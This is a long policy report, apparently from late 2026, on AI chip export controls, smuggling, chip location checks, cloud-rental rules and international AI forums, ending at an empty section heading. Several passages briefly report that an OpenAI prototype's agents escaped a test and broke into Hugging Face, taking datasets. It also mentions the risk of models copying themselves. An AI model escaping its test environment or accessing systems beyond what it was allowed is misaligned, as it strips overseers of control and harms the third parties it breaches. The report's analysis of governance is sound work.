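For biology and chemistry, controlling materials is the better safeguard against misuse of open-weight models, because a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used, or if they used no AI at all. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats model safeguards and DNA synthesis as two critical choke points and argues that no single measure is enough. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural epidemics.

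An attacker who hacks with an open-weight model doesn't need to order anything from a supplier who might refuse. Restricting the newest models can give defenders some months before downloadable models become as capable, but this helps only if they repair their software in that time.

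## Control over the supply of AI chips

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but training its successor takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can count those chips and block their sale. The chips, often called GPUs, carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

### Why chips are easier to control than other inputs

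An AI developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments have much less control over these than over chips. Much of the data can be copied from the public internet for almost nothing. Researchers publish many of their methods, and engineers take the rest with them when they change jobs. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, and it goes out of date within a few years, so a developer that wants to keep up has to keep buying.

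Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Nvidia has no chip factory, so TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its processors with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells those machines, for around $200 million each, and it delivers a few dozen a year. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A government with power over any one of these companies can interrupt the whole supply chain. American export law even covers chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

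China is trying to build its own supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell it an extreme ultraviolet machine, so Chinese factories make AI chips for Huawei with older equipment, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and Reuters' sources thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. If the project succeeded, foreign controls would be much less effective.

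### How many chips a large training run takes

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, illustrates the quantities involved. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this calculation uses 40 per cent of that speed. A 90-day run lasts about 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds.

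Work done by one chip: 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (7.0 × 10²¹) ≈ 14,300

The chips would cost about $500 million at an assumed price of $35,000 each, not including the building and network. Each chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the whole run would need about 29 megawatts, about as much as 24,000 average American homes use.

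The H200, an older Nvidia chip that the US government lets some Chinese companies buy, is less than half as fast. The same run would take about 32,500 H200s and perhaps 49 megawatts of power. Denying China the faster chips therefore makes a large run more expensive but does not prevent it, unless the seller also limits how many slower ones it sells.

### What China may buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences for advanced chips. The Biden administration introduced these export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips that stayed just inside the limits. In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

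The United States changed its own policy on China several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much faster H200. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

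BIS sorts chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200's is 36,000. The January policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed under a set limit. A seller must show that American customers will still have enough chips, send the chips to an independent American laboratory for testing, and ship no more than half as many to China as it sells in the United States. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

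| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips sold to a Chinese company | Licence, considered case by case |
| Blackwell-class chips sold to a Chinese company | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Advanced chips sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence, as for the parent company |
| Advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence since 19 November, with an exemption for American companies if the seller reports the sale |
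| Advanced chips for a data centre abroad that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence since 19 November, considered case by case |

BIS did not spell out the rule on subsidiaries until 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months without licences. Trump officials disputed that there was ever a gap.

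The Chinese government has also limited sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. With 10,000 chips, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take nearly ten months.

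Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why. At around $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may therefore not yet have been paid for most of the stock in Hong Kong, or one of the figures may be wrong.

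### The dispute of November 2026

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the licences BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The licences covered about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that companies asked to ship. If all the approved chips were H200s, they could complete 27 of the training runs in the example at the same time.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The former US official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China went to such companies, and doubts that officials seriously reviewed the risk (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026, also from Reuters).

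His percentage is right for approved chips, since the four companies account for 272,000 of the 879,000. But nobody has published how many of those chips arrived, and a Commerce official told the committee in July there had been "very few" shipments. Some recipients joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list mainly bars companies from Pentagon contracts and does not itself forbid exports to them. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake when the Pentagon first listed it in January 2025.

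The Commerce Department replied that its January policy imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and AMD said it complies with export law. The four Chinese companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The records show that Washington was willing to supply companies that its own defence department distrusts, but not that the Chinese military has used any of the chips.

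### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips were as fast as an H200, 140,000 would be enough for four of the training runs in the example, but 10,000 would be too few for one. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government stopped H20 sales. Nvidia responded that building data centres from smuggled chips makes no technical or economic sense, because it supports only authorised products.

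Figures from court cases are firmer but much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Smugglers typically buy through a company in a third country, which then sends the servers on with false paperwork. Inspectors could catch more smugglers by visiting the declared addresses, but in 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia.

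A sale inside the United States is not an export, so it generally needs no export licence. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, which gives China potential access to the technology.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip could report its location without a visit from an inspector. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in the chip. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can record an answer in advance because the number is new each time.

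The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

Maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the key, since a small computer in Singapore could then answer in the chip's place. A chip that never connects to the internet will not reply, but if several hundred chips failed to reply, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

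Congress is close to requiring some check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters use a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone somewhere it should not. This could be a signal from the chip, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) explains that inspections or company statements would also qualify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a House committee's March version lets the Commerce Department choose among these options and gives it up to a year to impose one. Inspections under that version would be "periodic", and Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, rightly objects that a company could move chips before a visit it expects.

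The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Reuters had already reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional location software.

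The security objection to location checks is harder to dismiss. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. Nvidia denied it and argued that any built-in remote control would help hackers. A location check doesn't need access to the user's data or the ability to switch the chip off. But software that must respond to outside messages gives attackers another possible way in, and foreign customers may suspect that a later update will do more than check the chip's location.

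The Chip Security Act is one of three bills that members of Congress want to pass as part of the annual defence bill. The second, the AI Overwatch Act, would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so a president could not allow them as Trump allowed sales of the H200. The third, the Match Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

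The bills have support in both parties. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats had pressed Trump over his dealings with President Xi Jinping in September. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the bill contains all three measures and Congress is on track to pass it within days.

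### Renting chips abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 14,300 B200s in Malaysia for 90 days. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, this costs about $124 million, a quarter of the chips' purchase price. The developer's engineers work from Beijing and the installed chips stay in Malaysia, so a location check would show every chip where it should be.

Until November, American controls covered the sale of chips but barely addressed their rental. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy", as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports. The Cloud Security Act, which he and Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspicious customers.

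The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November, goes much further. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The document also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. In an accompanying statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the bureau says, unusually for an agency, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote its rule.

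According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client advisory *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to complete the run in the example. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by splitting the run among them.

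A developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected centres. Training a large model that way is very inefficient because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but running a finished model is easy because each copy works independently. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media. An operator has to notice if a customer starts training a language model on the same chips.

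Much therefore depends on how well data centres know their customers. A Chinese company can rent computing power through an intermediary whose owners are hard to trace, and the operator has a financial reason not to investigate closely. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The threat may persuade Malaysia or Singapore to check operators more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to consider Chinese chips.

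### Less danger or a longer American lead

BIS justifies its cloud rule on the grounds that advanced models could help hostile governments with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. Controls reduce that danger if they keep computing power from armed forces that would use it in these ways. They do not address loss of control at an American developer, as in the Hugging Face breach.

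Supporters reply that slowing China could make American development safer too, because a company with a comfortable lead can delay a model for more tests without a Chinese competitor overtaking it. This would be a good argument if American companies used their lead that way. But they also compete with one another, and the White House accord does not ask them to hold back a dangerous model.

The lead is also short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models American companies offer to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models American companies have not released, so the full gap is probably longer.

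Neither estimate shows that the controls have failed, because the gap might have closed if there had been no controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. Chip controls also offer no protection against distillation, in which Chinese developers train their own models on the answers of an American one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

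The controls probably limit how much a country can use its models more than how good its best model is. A terrorist who wants help from a downloadable model needs only a few chips, so the controls hardly hinder misuse on that scale. An automated research programme with thousands of agents running experiments would need far more chips. If recursive self-improvement depends on such experiments, a chip shortage could slow it considerably in China, but American companies would not face that limit.

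Nvidia has long argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 weaken that argument, because a government that turns away chips it is allowed to buy does not intend to depend on them. The restrictions also weaken Washington's bargaining position, because the United States can offer to relax its controls in return for limits on dangerous AI only while China still wants the chips.

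## International forums and agreements on AI

The United States could negotiate a trade of chips for limits on dangerous AI in many forums, but none of them can stop a company from training a model. In 2026 governments discussed AI at the UN, at a summit in New Delhi, in the G20 and at three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi, and 38 countries signed up to a new AI organisation in Shanghai.

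The table sorts these forums and agreements by the most each can do. Some only give governments a place to talk, while others write voluntary standards for states or companies. A treaty can bind states, but it may contain very little about dangerous AI.

| Body | Members | Instrument | Legal force | Catastrophic risk in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discuss** | | | | |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Summary by the co-chairs | None | Yes, as part of a broad agenda without military AI |
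| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Declarations | None | Central in 2023 and 2024, marginal since |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Parallel announcements | None | Yes, through "incidents" that nobody has publicly defined |
| **Set standards** | | | | |
| OECD | 46 countries and the EU follow its AI principles | Recommendation | None | Only indirectly |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Code of conduct for developers | None | Yes, explicitly |
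| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Proposed Manchester Compact | Probably none | Yes, especially loss of control |
| **Bind** | | | | |
| Council of Europe | 46 members, open to others | Convention on AI and human rights | Binds states that ratify it, once five have | Not by name, and defence is excluded |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Founding agreement | Creates an organisation | "Safe" AI is one aim among several |

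### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as its scientific panel. Governments take part on equal terms, and companies, universities and campaign groups can also register. This openness is meant to include countries that other forums leave out. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had not taken part in any influential international process on AI.

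The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Catastrophic risk falls under the third, which also covered how to make different countries' rules compatible.

The session produced few commitments that governments could be held to. The scientific panel presented its report, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. Governments did not have to accept these priorities. Under the founding resolution, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, summarise the discussion, and delegates do not negotiate a text.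 This avoids disputes over wording, but it also means that governments do not have to make concessions.

Before the forum's first session, Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked whether UN member states would act, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The session ended four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be the first chance for all UN members to discuss that incident in this forum.

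### Four summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 as meetings about the dangers of frontier models. The declarations from later summits have more signatures but leave out most of the discussion of those dangers.

| Summit | Main government text | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No government that attended |
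| Seoul, May 2024 | Promised work on shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | Called for inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Promoted wider access to AI's benefits through voluntary schemes | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | No leading AI power |

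The Seoul summit came closest to producing a usable rule. Ministers there wanted to work out, before the next summit, at what point a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. A shared threshold would have let governments compare companies' safety frameworks. The statement from the next summit, in Paris, contained no threshold, and companies still set their own.

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A year later in New Delhi, the American delegation signed that summit's declaration, although its leader, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected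 global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration did not commit the United States to anything he objected to.

The summits achieved more through actions by individual governments and companies, which didn't require every attending country to agree. Britain announced its AI institute at Bletchley, and 16 companies made their safety promises in Seoul.

### The OECD and G7 codes

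The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One principle is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The principles are non-binding and too general to be used to judge whether a particular company has done enough. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more influence than any of the principles, because the EU copied it almost word for word into the AI Act.

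The G7's code of conduct, agreed in October 2023 under the Hiroshima Process, is more specific. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers should test whether their models can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and whether they have offensive hacking skills. They should also consider the risk, which made headlines three years later, that models will copy themselves or train other models. Governments now discuss this risk as recursive self-improvement.

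Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published answers in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but nobody inspects laboratories to check them.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international treaty on AI that would bind its parties. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

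Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention only states an intention to join it. The convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025, fewer than five had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but treaties there normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so ratification is unlikely soon.

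States that ratify the convention must have ways to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but each state makes that decision itself. A state may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or choose other measures that serve the same purpose. A conference of the parties reviews progress but cannot fine states.

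The exemptions cover much of what could make AI destructive:

- National defence is outside the convention entirely.
- No party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

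OpenAI's escaped prototype was an unreleased research system, so its testing would otherwise fall outside the convention. A government could argue that the breach interfered with somebody's privacy, which would bring the testing back under the convention, but the datasets the agents took were mostly about hacking tests. The convention is a human rights treaty, much better suited to a biased welfare system than to an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

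### China's new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July.

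It is not yet fully operational. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of the 38 founding members at that time to approve the agreement domestically.

The organisation's stated goals include more international cooperation, wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These goals do not limit what a member may build. Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Guterres attended the launch and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

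Critics can reasonably see the organisation as a Chinese attempt to gather countries that will buy Chinese technology and support Beijing's positions elsewhere. It could still be useful if it taught members' officials to test AI models, since many members have no AI institute and few other forums offer such training. But Chinese developers make most of the leading downloadable models, so China would have to let those officials publish unflattering results about Chinese companies.

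### The official channel between Washington and Beijing

As of December 2026, the United States and China have an official channel for discussing AI. The Biden administration held one round of talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials first met for the new talks that September, during a round of trade negotiations.

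The two presidents then made the talks regular during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, agreeing on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text suggests otherwise. The disagreement is trivial, but it appeared within a day of an agreement meant to prevent misunderstandings.

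Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has committed to letting the other test its models.

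Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varies across the quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of AI not being autonomous in "major military actions", and finally of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. Under the last version, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

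### What would happen after an alert

It is not clear which incidents should trigger use of the incident channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not reveal who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, but this makes the new channel sound better defined than it is.

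If an American company's agents left a test and got into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers and might suspect American spies. Washington should be able to use the channel to quickly explain that this is an accident and how to block the agents, which could prevent retaliation.

The White House can pass on only what it knows. During the Cold War each government controlled its own missiles, but AI agents belong to companies. In July OpenAI did not at first connect its test with the Hugging Face breach, and no American federal statute requires a developer to report such an accident. A hotline between two capitals could therefore go unused all weekend while the company works out what happened. A law requiring developers to report accidents within hours would help more than better communications equipment.

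Beijing would also have to believe the message. A government that had deliberately attacked a power company might well call it an accident. American officials could make the explanation more credible by sending the agents' logs, but these might reveal how the AI company's best model works, and that company would object.

The talks also depend on broader US-China relations. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as part of the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That arrangement gave officials an existing schedule and an American negotiator with access to the president, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt talks about escaped AI agents.

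There is still a good case for US-China talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China learns something in return, which opponents will see as a drawback. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems about right, since officials will handle a crisis better if they already know each other.

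### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September 2026 that he would use it to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. He argued that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

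On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
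4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The second principle would be the easiest to turn into a rule, because California and New York already have laws that set deadlines for incident reports. The G20 could agree on one deadline and a common definition of an incident. The first principle is more important but much harder, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced agent does what people want. Governments could agree on it only as a goal, or as a condition that a company must meet before going further. Such a condition would resemble a conditional ban on superintelligence, which Burnham has not proposed.

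The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, so that governments can discuss them there. Negotiations would run through 2027. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer may win over some governments that could not otherwise check a developer's claims.

His first obstacle is a G20 ministerial statement from September 2026 that emphasised national sovereignty, which both Britain and China agreed to. Sovereignty does not rule out a compact, because states use their sovereignty whenever they sign an agreement. But a government that dislikes the third principle can now cite the statement to insist that only its own experts will check its own companies. Checks by a developer's home government would be better than none, but they would do little to reassure a rival, especially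 one that suspects the government and the company of working together.

The G20 also has no permanent secretariat or court, and it works by consensus. The compact most needs the United States and China, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a hoax. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance, as a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). China could still support a G20 compact, but it has a reason not to let a British-led text become the main one.

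Burnham is asking other governments to accept independent checks that British law does not require. Britain's institute tests models only when companies let it. A short act of Parliament requiring these checks would make him more persuasive in Miami.

### Why there are so many forums and so few obligations

The need for consensus helps explain why strict clauses are weakened or dropped. If each of the G20's 21 members independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a strict clause, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.9²¹, or about 11 per cent. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a clause with wide support can still fail. Negotiators respond by weakening the clause until the least willing member accepts it. The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without unanimous support, but they are only recommendations.

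A government that fails in one forum can try another or found its own. China got an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and Britain may get a compact named after Manchester, without either needing the other's agreement. Starting a forum brings a leader immediate attention, whereas a binding rule burdens companies and voters at home. The calendar is also crowded. The Global Dialogue shared its week in Geneva with two other UN gatherings on digital technology, and in August China and the UN held another dialogue, on AI and human development, in Xi'an (Xinhua, *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development*, 2026). A small foreign ministry cannot send an expert to all of these, which undermines the purpose of including more countries.

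Rivalry makes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, less willing to accept obligations. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Disputes over chips and export controls remained open at Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That is more than Washington has offered, though it is easy for the country that is behind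 to favour rules that might slow the one ahead.

Many poorer governments have a different priority. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Global Dialogue, said that developing countries fear AI will leave them behind and that they may never catch up. His colleague from El Salvador, Egriselda López, pointed out that some still struggle with internet connections. A limit on frontier training restricts something such governments cannot do anyway, while cheap computing power or trained staff would help them immediately. They also care about the danger, since an escaped agent can reach a hospital in any country, but they will reasonably ask what they get for their support.

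Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to safe models and computing power in return for support for limits on dangerous models. At present, governments mostly discuss these issues in separate forums, with access discussed in Shanghai and danger in the G20.

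### Does talk lead to law?

Diplomats who defend these meetings can cite the ozone treaties as a precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than research and cooperation, but the agreement gave negotiators a forum, shared evidence and a procedure for adding rules. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and production of most of them has since almost ended. On a smaller scale, international agreements on AI have also shaped law. European law now includes the OECD's definition of AI, and California has made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework a legal duty.

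Sceptics cite climate change. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and have met almost every year since, while global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half. Leaders and companies that want to avoid a law can point to the next summit. An industry that helps write a voluntary code also has some influence over what legislators later regard as normal.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few producers, which makes a deal easier to negotiate and enforce. In other respects it is closer to climate change. The chemical makers could develop substitutes and keep selling to the same customers, but a developer that gives up its next frontier model has nothing equivalent to sell. Scientists had also measured the ozone hole before the Montreal Protocol was signed, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts.

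The two precedents suggest what to look for in a draft, though neither settles the question. Vienna led to law partly because negotiators could attach numbers to it later. Most AI declarations contain nothing specific enough for a legislature to copy. Parliament and Congress could put the Manchester Compact's wording into a statute if it required reports within 72 hours and defined an incident so that it covered the Hugging Face breach. If the Compact only required reports "promptly", every government could claim to comply already.

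## How a binding treaty could be verified

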